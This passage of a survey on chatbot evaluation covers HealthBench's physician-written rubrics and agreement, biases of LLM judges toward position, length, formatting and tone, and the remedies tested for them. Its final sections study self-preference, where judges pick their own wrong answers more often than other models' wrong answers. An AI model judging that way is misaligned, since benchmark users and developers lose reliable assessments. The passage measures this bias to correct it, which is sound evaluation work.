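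Experts rated some proposals again about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. If experts' own scores change this much, two experts can't be expected to match exactly. The team doesn't report how many scores it collected, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth.

Lin and colleagues argue that experts hold different but equally reasonable standards. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because an expert whose scores are hard for a model to predict may have a distinctive standard, use an unusual part of the scale, or be inconsistent.

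### How HealthBench builds physicians' views into its scores

The specialists discussed so far only rated conversations, but in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test chatbots on health questions, they also wrote the rubric. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026). OpenAI used a language model to generate most of the conversations from situations physicians had listed, then filtered them for realism. Physicians then wrote criteria for each conversation. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

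Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is

(points for the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available),

and a system's overall score is the average over conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The weights can decide which system wins. For the two replies about rice in the first section, suppose a physician gives 8 points for telling the user to discard the rice, 4 for explaining why reheating doesn't help, 3 for storage tips and −8 for recommending reheating. System A gets 12 of 15 points, or 0.80, and System B gets 3 − 8 = −5, or −0.33. A second author might give 3 points for discarding the rice and 8 for storage tips, leave the explanation at 4, and forget the penalty. B then wins by 0.53 to 0.47, although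 both authors would agree on what each reply contains. *GAPS* (2025), a paper on a rival benchmark, similarly criticizes HealthBench for prioritizing criteria without a transparent rationale.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, released alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The benchmark uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. OpenAI also relies on physicians' criteria outside these benchmarks. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics.

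### How often the physicians agreed

OpenAI had physicians check a sample of replies against 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated and which recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

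The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so guessing at that rate would produce about 65% agreement. Chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.36. Physicians had already vetted these criteria, so agreement could be lower on criteria written for single conversations.

Missing information was one cause of disagreement among physicians, who disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They disagreed on 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, meaning the evidence was unsettled, and on almost the same share (13.2%) when there was no uncertainty. Writing clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

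### What the check on the grading model covers

OpenAI validated GPT-4.1 as a judge against these physician labels, using macro F1. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is correct when it uses that label with the share of true instances it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common label. Marking everything as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but give a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

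*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports a much higher figure from a separate check, in which GPT-4.1 matched physicians' final judgments on 189 of 197 items (96%). Two physicians agreed almost perfectly on these items (kappa = 0.897), and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers had removed five items with conflicting criteria, and the rest were probably more clear-cut than those in OpenAI's check. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4.1 applies clear criteria well and struggles where physicians also struggle.

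Neither check tests whether the criteria are right. If a criterion rewards bad advice, a judge that applies it faithfully gets a perfect score. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* makes this distinction about its own kidney-disease benchmark, where one researcher wrote the cases, the eligibility criteria and the correct answers, and a second rater only applied the criteria.

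Some of HealthBench's criteria are wrong. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had Japanese physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first aid, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication.

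### Ways that specialist labels can skew a benchmark

Specialists can push scores in a particular direction through their ratings, their criteria or both. The evidence for five such effects is uneven.

| Source of skew | Possible effect on the ranking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hurts systems that happen to get strict raters | Measured, and small in HealthBench |
| School of thought | Helps systems that share the raters' approach | Argued |
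| Narrow recruitment | Helps systems that know the raters' guidelines and institutions | Measured for criteria moved to Japan |
| Few raters per item | Leaves single labels unreliable | Measured |
| Criteria users don't share | Helps systems that suit specialists better than users | Measured for empathy, argued for medicine |

In HealthBench, the identity of the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variation in labels, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks criteria as met about 7 percentage points more often. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates lowered disagreement by only 0.06 points.

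Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explains another 15.8% of the variation, and they treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. That overstates the noise, because the remainder also includes real differences in the quality of the replies, which their model has no term for. The disagreement rate gives a rough correction. When two raters give yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of the variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same reply. Very little of that disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter overall.

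Differences between schools of thought and simple carelessness would both appear in this disagreement as a physician-by-case interaction. The data can't separate them because no physician rated the same case twice. Disagreement was no higher where the medical evidence was unsettled, which is some evidence against rival schools being a major cause, though OpenAI's choice of consensus criteria may have removed the topics on which schools differ. A direct test would be to have therapists from two traditions rate the same replies, then check whether each group favours chatbots that work in its own style.

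Criteria can also be specific to one country's health system. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain was in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues machine-translated the benchmark into Japanese, none of 54 replies met that criterion. After they adapted the criterion to Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the same replies met it. Across conversations that they left unchanged, verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose text they modified, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded identical criteria.

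The overall rankings of 18 models before and after adaptation were similar (Kendall's tau = 0.817), but some neighbouring models changed places. On the translated version, the Japanese medical model Weblab-MedLLM beat GPT-6.1-Sol by 0.517 to 0.497. After adaptation, GPT-6.1-Sol led by 0.574 to 0.510. Corrected errors and rewritten conversations account for part of the change, so national differences don't explain all of it. HealthBench did recruit widely, whereas *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) acknowledges that its five clinical tasks rely mainly on British and American guidance and have one expert label per criterion.

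In HealthBench's agreement data, 94% of the cases had exactly two raters, so a disagreement left no majority. At a chance-corrected agreement of 0.36, a single case would need the average of about seven physicians' ratings to reach a reliability of 0.8. The low reliability matters most when researchers use such labels to check an LLM judge item by item.

Physicians' criteria can also describe an answer that physicians would not write. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Physicians answered 285 of its cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 34% of the criteria on average. OpenAI also reported that its models outscored physicians on HealthBench, but noted that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. A long checklist rewards thoroughness, but a patient deciding whether to go to hospital tonight may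 prefer three sentences. These comparisons involve only physicians, so they can't show what patients would prefer.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to using specialists' opinions as the standard when data on treated patients' outcomes could be used instead. A benchmark that treats expert opinion as correct will lower a system's score for departing from it, even when the system's advice would lead to better outcomes.

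## Experiments that change the order, length or format of what a judge reads

A physician and a crowdworker may disagree about a reply because they want different things from it. LLM judges allow a stricter test of bias, because a researcher can show the same judge the same two responses repeatedly. The researcher keeps the content fixed, changes one feature that shouldn't matter, such as which response comes first, and counts how many verdicts change. A judge that changes its verdict when the responses swap places was wrong at least once, even if nobody knows which response is better.

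Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran tests of this kind on five judges from 2024 and 2025. Each test used 50 questions, with two responses per question that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the position test, the two responses were identical. In the length test, a language model had padded one response without adding facts, on average from 64 words to 178. In the style test, one response used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. The bias score is

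b = P(judge picks the response with the feature) − P(judge picks the other response),

where the feature is coming first, being longer or using markdown. All five judges scored at most 0.04 for position, but they differed widely on the other two.

| Judge | Length bias | Style bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
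| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

### Leaning towards a slot and reversing a verdict

Soumik's position scores seem to conflict with other recent results. Jha's three judges reversed 24% to 45% of their verdicts when the responses switched places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges chose between summaries of news articles and reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts.

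This is partly because a lean and a reversal rate measure different things. Suppose a judge must name a winner and sees every pair in both orders. Let F be the share of pairs where it picks the first slot both times, and S the share where it picks the second slot both times. The reversal rate is F + S, while the net lean, which Soumik's score measures, is F − S. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 had an F of 52% and an S of 1%, so nearly all of its reversals favoured the first slot. When the summaries came first, GPT-OSS-120b had an F of 11.3% and an S of 12.3%, so it reversed 24% of its verdicts with a net lean of only one percentage point.

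*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4.1-mini. The response shown first won the majority of verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly different from half. But order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29, with the judge favoring the first response on some and the second on others.

Soumik's test also made position bias hard to detect. A judge that notices two responses are identical can call a tie, and it will then score 0 however it treats different responses of similar quality. GPT-4o, for example, showed position bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which used different responses and asked for a winner. Moving a response to second place made GPT-4o choose it less often, by about 22 percentage points. Soumik's MT-Bench data also suggest position bias. When a response had to win in both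 orders, the judges' tie rates rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, so they must have changed their verdicts on at least roughly that share of pairs.

Newer judges are also less sensitive to the order of responses. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often a judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, then subtracted how often it did so when the original prompt was sent twice. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts after the swap and 9% when the prompt was repeated, an excess of 6 percentage points. The excess was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, so the instruction alone did not remove the effect in the older models.

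Position bias may still matter for current judges when two responses are very close. Zarei and colleagues used summaries that were nearly paraphrases of each other, while Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one response was known to be better. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which cost far less to run and return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24. One of them, Clef, had an excess of 14 although it is based on Qwen3.8-27B.

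A judge's preference can also depend on where the article appears in the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary when the article came before both summaries, and the second when the article came after them.

### What showing both orders can fix

A judge with position bias might, for example, give one extra point to whichever response comes first. The usual remedy is still that of Zheng and colleagues, which is to have the judge compare the two responses in both orders and call a tie if its verdicts conflict.

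| Question | A's true lead | A's lead when shown first | A's lead when shown second | Average lead | Verdict from both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4 (A wins) | +2 (A wins) | +3 | A |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1.5 (A wins) | −0.5 (B wins) | +0.5 | Tie |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 (A wins) | −0.5 (B wins) | +0.5 | Tie |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 (A wins) | −1.5 (B wins) | −0.5 | Tie |
| 5 | −3 | −2 (B wins) | −4 (B wins) | −3 | B |

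A is better on three of the five questions, so its true win rate is 60%. The judge gives it 80% if it always comes first and 20% if it always comes second. If the judge sees both orders and ties count as half a win, A gets 50%. Order no longer helps either system, but A's small lead is lost because all the close questions become ties.

Averaging the leads instead of the verdicts keeps that advantage if the judge gives numbers and the bonus for coming first is the same size in both orders. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the typed decision models' probabilities over both orders, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points, and each comparison had to be run twice.

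A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with known correct choices. With the responses in their original order, the judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap and on 47–51% of the pairs where it reversed. About a third of the stable verdicts were therefore wrong. Accuracy on the pairs with reversed verdicts is almost guaranteed to be near 50%, since a judge that reverses is right in one order and wrong in the other.

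Another remedy is to let the judge call a tie. On its own, this made judges less consistent between the two orders in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight combinations, partly because judges now switched between naming a winner and calling a tie. Results improved when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary first and then compared the two on one criterion at a time. This reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without ties or analyses. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and they called a tie both times on more than half. When they simply had to choose the better summary, they had named the same winner in both orders on 47% to 76% of pairs. Much of the added consistency therefore came from judges calling ties instead of choosing a winner.

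### Length

In Soumik's length test, three judges clearly favoured the padded responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter ones. Its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless it called most of the other pairs ties. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, which left the longer version more complete. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could all recognize useful length.

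Lukassen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the bias can change direction. They used pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer than the other. In the five judges from 2026, padding the clearer answer changed 10 to 19 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while padding the less clear answer changed at most 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding on either answer. The benchmark they adapted, CALM, padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding appears perfectly robust in that test because it would have rejected that answer anyway. Penalizing padding is not necessarily a bias, since clarity was the main difference between the two answers and padding reduces it.

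Length can dominate the results when experimenters don't control it. In Zarei and colleagues' comparison of first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. The team then had each model rewrite its summary until a word counter confirmed it was close to 10% of the article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, but winners were on average only about one word longer than losers, so most of the remaining preference probably reflected content. The original 74% probably included some legitimate preference too, since a longer summary can hold more facts.

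Length limits suit summaries better than conversations, because a good chatbot gives a two-sentence answer when that is enough, and a benchmark that fixes the length can't measure this skill. Some leaderboards instead let response length vary and adjust the win rates for it afterwards.

LLM judges also seem to rely on length when they rate verbosity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three LLM judges rate responses from 25 models. Across models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at r = 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The verbosity scale covered habits such as disclaimers and unrequested offers of help, so a long answer wouldn't necessarily score high on it.

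Most of that difference may come from noise in the human ratings. Contreras estimated their reliability at 0.31. Dividing the 0.44 correlation by the square root of 0.31 gives 0.79, the correlation expected if the ratings had no random error. People may therefore rely on length almost as much as judges do.

### Formatting and tone

Style bias was by far the largest effect in most of Soumik's judges. To check whether people share it, Soumik had two annotators choose between the markdown and prose versions of 30 responses. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for Llama. GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%.

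Two annotators are too few to establish how much formatting people want, especially as they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The bias also varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on maths questions, meaning it always chose markdown, and 0.00 on creative writing. Headings and lists may actually help someone follow a worked solution, but 30 pairs are too few to check this for each topic.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also recommends converting responses to a common format before judging. This would remove the bias, but the judge could no longer give credit for formatting that real users find helpful.

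Emotional tone had even larger effects than padding in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29 to 38 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the judges from 2026. Almost always, the judge turned against the better answer after its tone changed. Adding an invented citation to the better answer changed 26 to 35 verdicts. Some of these reactions look reasonable. A benchmark for helpful assistants should probably mark down an angry answer that includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" and an invented citation in which Nelson Mandela discusses when a bird leaves its nest, both of which appeared in the tests.

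### How much the remedies helped

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight remedies. For four of the remedies, the table shows how often the judges matched human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. In the combined remedy, the judge sees the two responses in both orders, each time scoring five criteria and reasoning step by step. If the two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
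|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Five of the 20 gains were significant at the 5% level: the combined remedy for Claude (+11.5 points), Flash (+7.5) and Llama (+4.5), reasoning for Claude (+7.3), and both orders for Flash (+4.7). With 20 comparisons, about one should reach that level by chance, so Soumik also applied a stricter threshold. Soumik reports in some parts of the paper that three gains met it and in others that two did, because Claude's gain from reasoning passes in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004). The combined remedy's gains for Claude and Flash pass in both tests.

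Higher agreement with people did not come from less bias. The combined remedy shifted four of the five judges towards longer responses. GPT-4o's length score, for example, rose from −0.04 to +0.28. The remedy left Gemini 2.5 Pro's style bias almost unchanged at 0.74 and slightly raised Claude's, to 0.73.

For Flash and Llama, the gain more likely comes from calling more ties. The human labels were ties 24% of the time, but with the plain prompt both judges called a tie on about 4% of comparisons. The combined remedy raised this to 16% for Flash and 20% for Llama, giving them more chances to match the human ties. This doesn't explain Claude's improvement, because its ties fell from 24% to 12%. With the plain prompt, Claude called about as many ties as people did, but evidently often on pairs that people had not labeled as ties.

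LLMBar is a set of deliberately tricky comparisons in which one response is clearly better. Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the drop was significant for three judges. Much of this loss comes from the scoring rule, which counts every tie as an error. When a judge's verdict changes with the order, it is right in one of the two orders, so giving half credit for the resulting ties would roughly restore its original score. Step-by-step reasoning with a single order raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

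### Judges on long conversations

All these experiments used summaries or single answers, apart from MT-Bench's two-turn conversations. In a longer conversation, a judge also has to connect what the chatbot says now with what it said or agreed to several turns earlier.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of generated conversations about the same document, with a single flaw planted in one turn of one conversation. For example, the chatbot may contradict an earlier answer or forget an instruction about which topics to skip. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. This makes lucky guesses less likely to earn credit than if the judge only had to pick a conversation, where guessing would be right half the time.

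Scores varied widely across 21 judges, and weak judges tended to label every kind of flaw as evasion. Tang and colleagues' main ranking combines flaws from all turns, so it doesn't show whether judges overlook early ones. Planting the same flaw early in some conversations and late in others would test this directly, and their generator already records which turn contains the flaw.

Each judge read whole transcripts in two formats, either comparing two conversations or scoring one at a time from 1 to 10. The ranking of the judges changed noticeably between the formats (rank correlation 0.81), so a judge that is good at spotting the worse of two conversations is not always good at scoring one alone.

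Scoring turn by turn also requires deciding how much of the conversation the judge should see. *SKG-Eval* (2026) used two prompts for a GPT-4o judge, one with only the current message and reply, and the other with the conversation so far. Only the second prompt covers consistency with earlier turns. If a chatbot first says that cooked rice keeps for three days and later says a week, a judge that sees only the later reply can't detect the contradiction. Averaging such scores over many turns wouldn't reveal it either.

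Benchmark designers must also decide how much each turn counts. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) has a judge score every turn and gives the first two special weights, on the grounds that early turns disproportionately affect how people perceive a conversation. In its main results, the first two turns get a weight of 0.10 each and the remaining turns share 0.80 equally. In a ten-turn conversation, every turn therefore gets 0.10, as in a plain average. If the conversation ends after six turns, the first two still get 0.10 each but the other four get 0.20 each, so the early turns count for less than they would in a plain average. These settings can't show whether giving early turns more weight changes a benchmark's results.

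### How much context human raters see

How much of the conversation annotators see also affects human labels. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, had crowdworkers judge replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Different groups saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers rated each reply for relevance (yes or no) and usefulness (on a three-point scale). When rating usefulness, they also saw the user's next message.

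| Context shown | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| None, plus the user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Workers who saw no context rated replies more positively. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers gave replies the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against them. Seeing the full conversation helped workers agree on relevance but not on usefulness. When they judged usefulness, the earlier messages sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, a user might say they planned to watch a film after saying earlier that they had already seen it.

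Context also changed the labels themselves. Workers who saw all of the context and workers who saw none gave the same usefulness label to only 15% of replies. Random choices among three labels would match about 33% of the time, so the extra context must have shifted the ratings systematically.

Showing the user's original request produced the highest agreement on both questions, with far less reading. That doesn't establish that these labels were the most accurate, and showing only the request suited these conversations because users rarely changed what they were looking for. The size of the shift in usefulness ratings still matters for anyone checking a judge against human labels. If the judge reads the whole conversation and the annotators saw only one turn, their ratings may differ even when both accurately rate what they were shown.

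## Telling self-preference apart from a real difference in quality

Self-preference is harder to test for than position bias. An experimenter can swap the order of two responses without changing their text, but changing which model wrote a response means using a different text, which may be better or worse. A strong model that ranks its own responses first may be right, so the MT-Bench paper could not establish whether the high win rate GPT-4 gave its own responses was a bias.

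Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem in the terms of the Bradley-Terry model. When a judge compares its own response with another model's,

P(judge picks its own) = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here δ is how much better the judge's own response really is, and b is the judge's bias towards it. A judge that picks its own response 75% of the time has δ + b = 1.1. It could be a better model with no bias (δ = 1.1, b = 0), an equally good model with a strong bias (δ = 0, b = 1.1), or anything in between. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the sum but can't separate δ from b. That requires other information about quality, which researchers have tried to get in several ways.

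### Questions with checkable answers

The most direct way to tell them apart is to use questions that have an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders. The informative questions are those where exactly one of the two answers is right, because the judge's preference is then either correct or incorrect.

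Judges that picked their own answers more often were also better at the tasks, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to an informative maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on these problems and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

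These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model judging its own answers has the right one on 96 of 100 informative problems and picks all 96. It also picks 86% of its four wrong answers, or about 3.4. Its own answer is then right in 96 of the 99.4 cases where it picks it, or 96.6%. Picking most of its own wrong answers adds only about three points to its win rate because there are so few of them.

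The design measures quality only by correctness, which suits arithmetic better than conversation. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the pattern to carry over to open-ended tasks, since these often contain checkable parts, such as the facts in a persuasive essay. That is plausible for factual errors, but you can't use an answer key to judge which of two accurate replies explains something better.

### A panel of other models instead of an answer key

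For open-ended requests, Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer key with the votes of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their bias score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate this panel gives it.

Including the panel's ratings can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. In a comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. These two numbers alone suggest that Qwen slightly favors its own responses. But the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own responses.

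Human annotators agreed only moderately with the panel. On 100 comparisons between a large and a small Llama model, the panel gave the large one 66% of the wins and the annotators gave it 63%. The panel and the annotators chose the same winner 74% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43. With so few comparisons, the win rate from the panel could easily be off by several points, while many of the larger judges had bias scores of only two or three points.

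The method also assumes that the panel's own biases are small or cancel out. Its score depends on the opponent as well as the judge, so scores from different pairings are not directly comparable. For example, a bias of b = 0.4 raises a judge's win rate from 50% to 60% against an equally good model, but only from 88% to 92% against a much weaker one.

The largest bias scores came from small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, and Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time. If the panel picked those answers 8.3% of the time, the judge would get a bias score of 41.7 without favouring itself.

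### Wrong answers from other models

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested judges on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competitor's, and measured how likely the judge was to pick it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and repeated the test. A judge that is merely confused should pick either losing answer equally often, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

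The table shows some of their results. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Picks its own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
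| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model was close to choosing at random. Over 37,448 queries, the baseline removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

The 89.6% reduction makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is for some judges. It is an average of relative reductions, so a judge with a negative difference counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets judges that favour themselves. The starting figure also included more than bias, since choosing at random would score 50%. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 62% of its own wrong answers to knowledge questions and 43% of other models' wrong answers, which is a large advantage for its own answers.

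Some of this advantage may come from the judge making the same mistake as the response, regardless of who wrote it. If a model works out 12 where the right answer is 14, it will tend to pick a response that says 12 over one that says 14. Another model's wrong answer might be 15, which would not get this advantage. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and report consistent results with more uncertainty. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B was already based on only 20 questions. The cause of the advantage matters less for a benchmark, because the judge's own model gets undeserved credit either way.

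The baseline also assumes that the two losing answers are equally bad. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been closer in quality to the winning summaries than GPT-4's were. That would explain the −17.8 without GPT-4 being biased against its own summaries. On open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which answer was worse, so these results have the same weaknesses as a model panel.

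### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only responses that are about equally good, so that δ is close to zero. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this without human labels, using responses from 20 models to 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 responses from 0 to 10, and two responses to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

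Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing one of its own responses and one of equal quality from another model, in both orders. Its own-pick rate is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own response both times. For the baseline, it judged pairs of equal-quality responses from two other models, with one response designated as the target. The baseline rate is the share of these pairs in which it chose the target both times. The bias score is the own-pick rate minus the baseline rate.

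| Judge | Own-pick rate | Baseline rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, and nine significantly favoured those of other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias score, but it picked the better response in 87% of pairs where the quality gap was large, more often than any other model.

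Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general tastes in style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Suppose a judge always prefers markdown and always writes in it, while half of the other models' responses use it. The judge picks its own response over every plain one and over half of the formatted ones, for an own-pick rate of 0.75. But the baseline counts each pair of other models' responses twice, with each response as the target once, so its rate is 0.5 whatever the judge's taste. The bias score is therefore 0.25, even though the judge ignores who wrote each response. Subtracting the baseline does remove the effect of inconsistency, since a judge that often reverses its verdict when the order of the responses changes will have low rates in both columns.

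The matching is also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on an average response, about twice the tolerance for calling two responses equal. Three human experts who grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. Noisy matching should make strong models look biased toward their own responses, because a strong model's response that ties with a weak model's probably scored lower than it deserved. However, the bias scores were not clearly related to the models' average quality, so this noise is unlikely to explain most of the results.

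To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges pick a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five picks decided the verdict. Across four of the most biased judges, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was less than 20%.

Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict reduces self-preference in some cases and increases it in others. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges, especially those trained to reason at length, less likely to pick their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues retested this against their baseline, self-preference fell for some judges but rose for some Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly.

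### Comparing judges on the same candidate

All these methods try to measure quality and then remove its effect. A crossed experiment, in which every judge rates the same responses, can cancel out differences in quality without measuring them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Who Judges Matters*, using four open-weight model families from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge rated its own output, so the experiment measures family preference, the tendency to favour other models from the same family.

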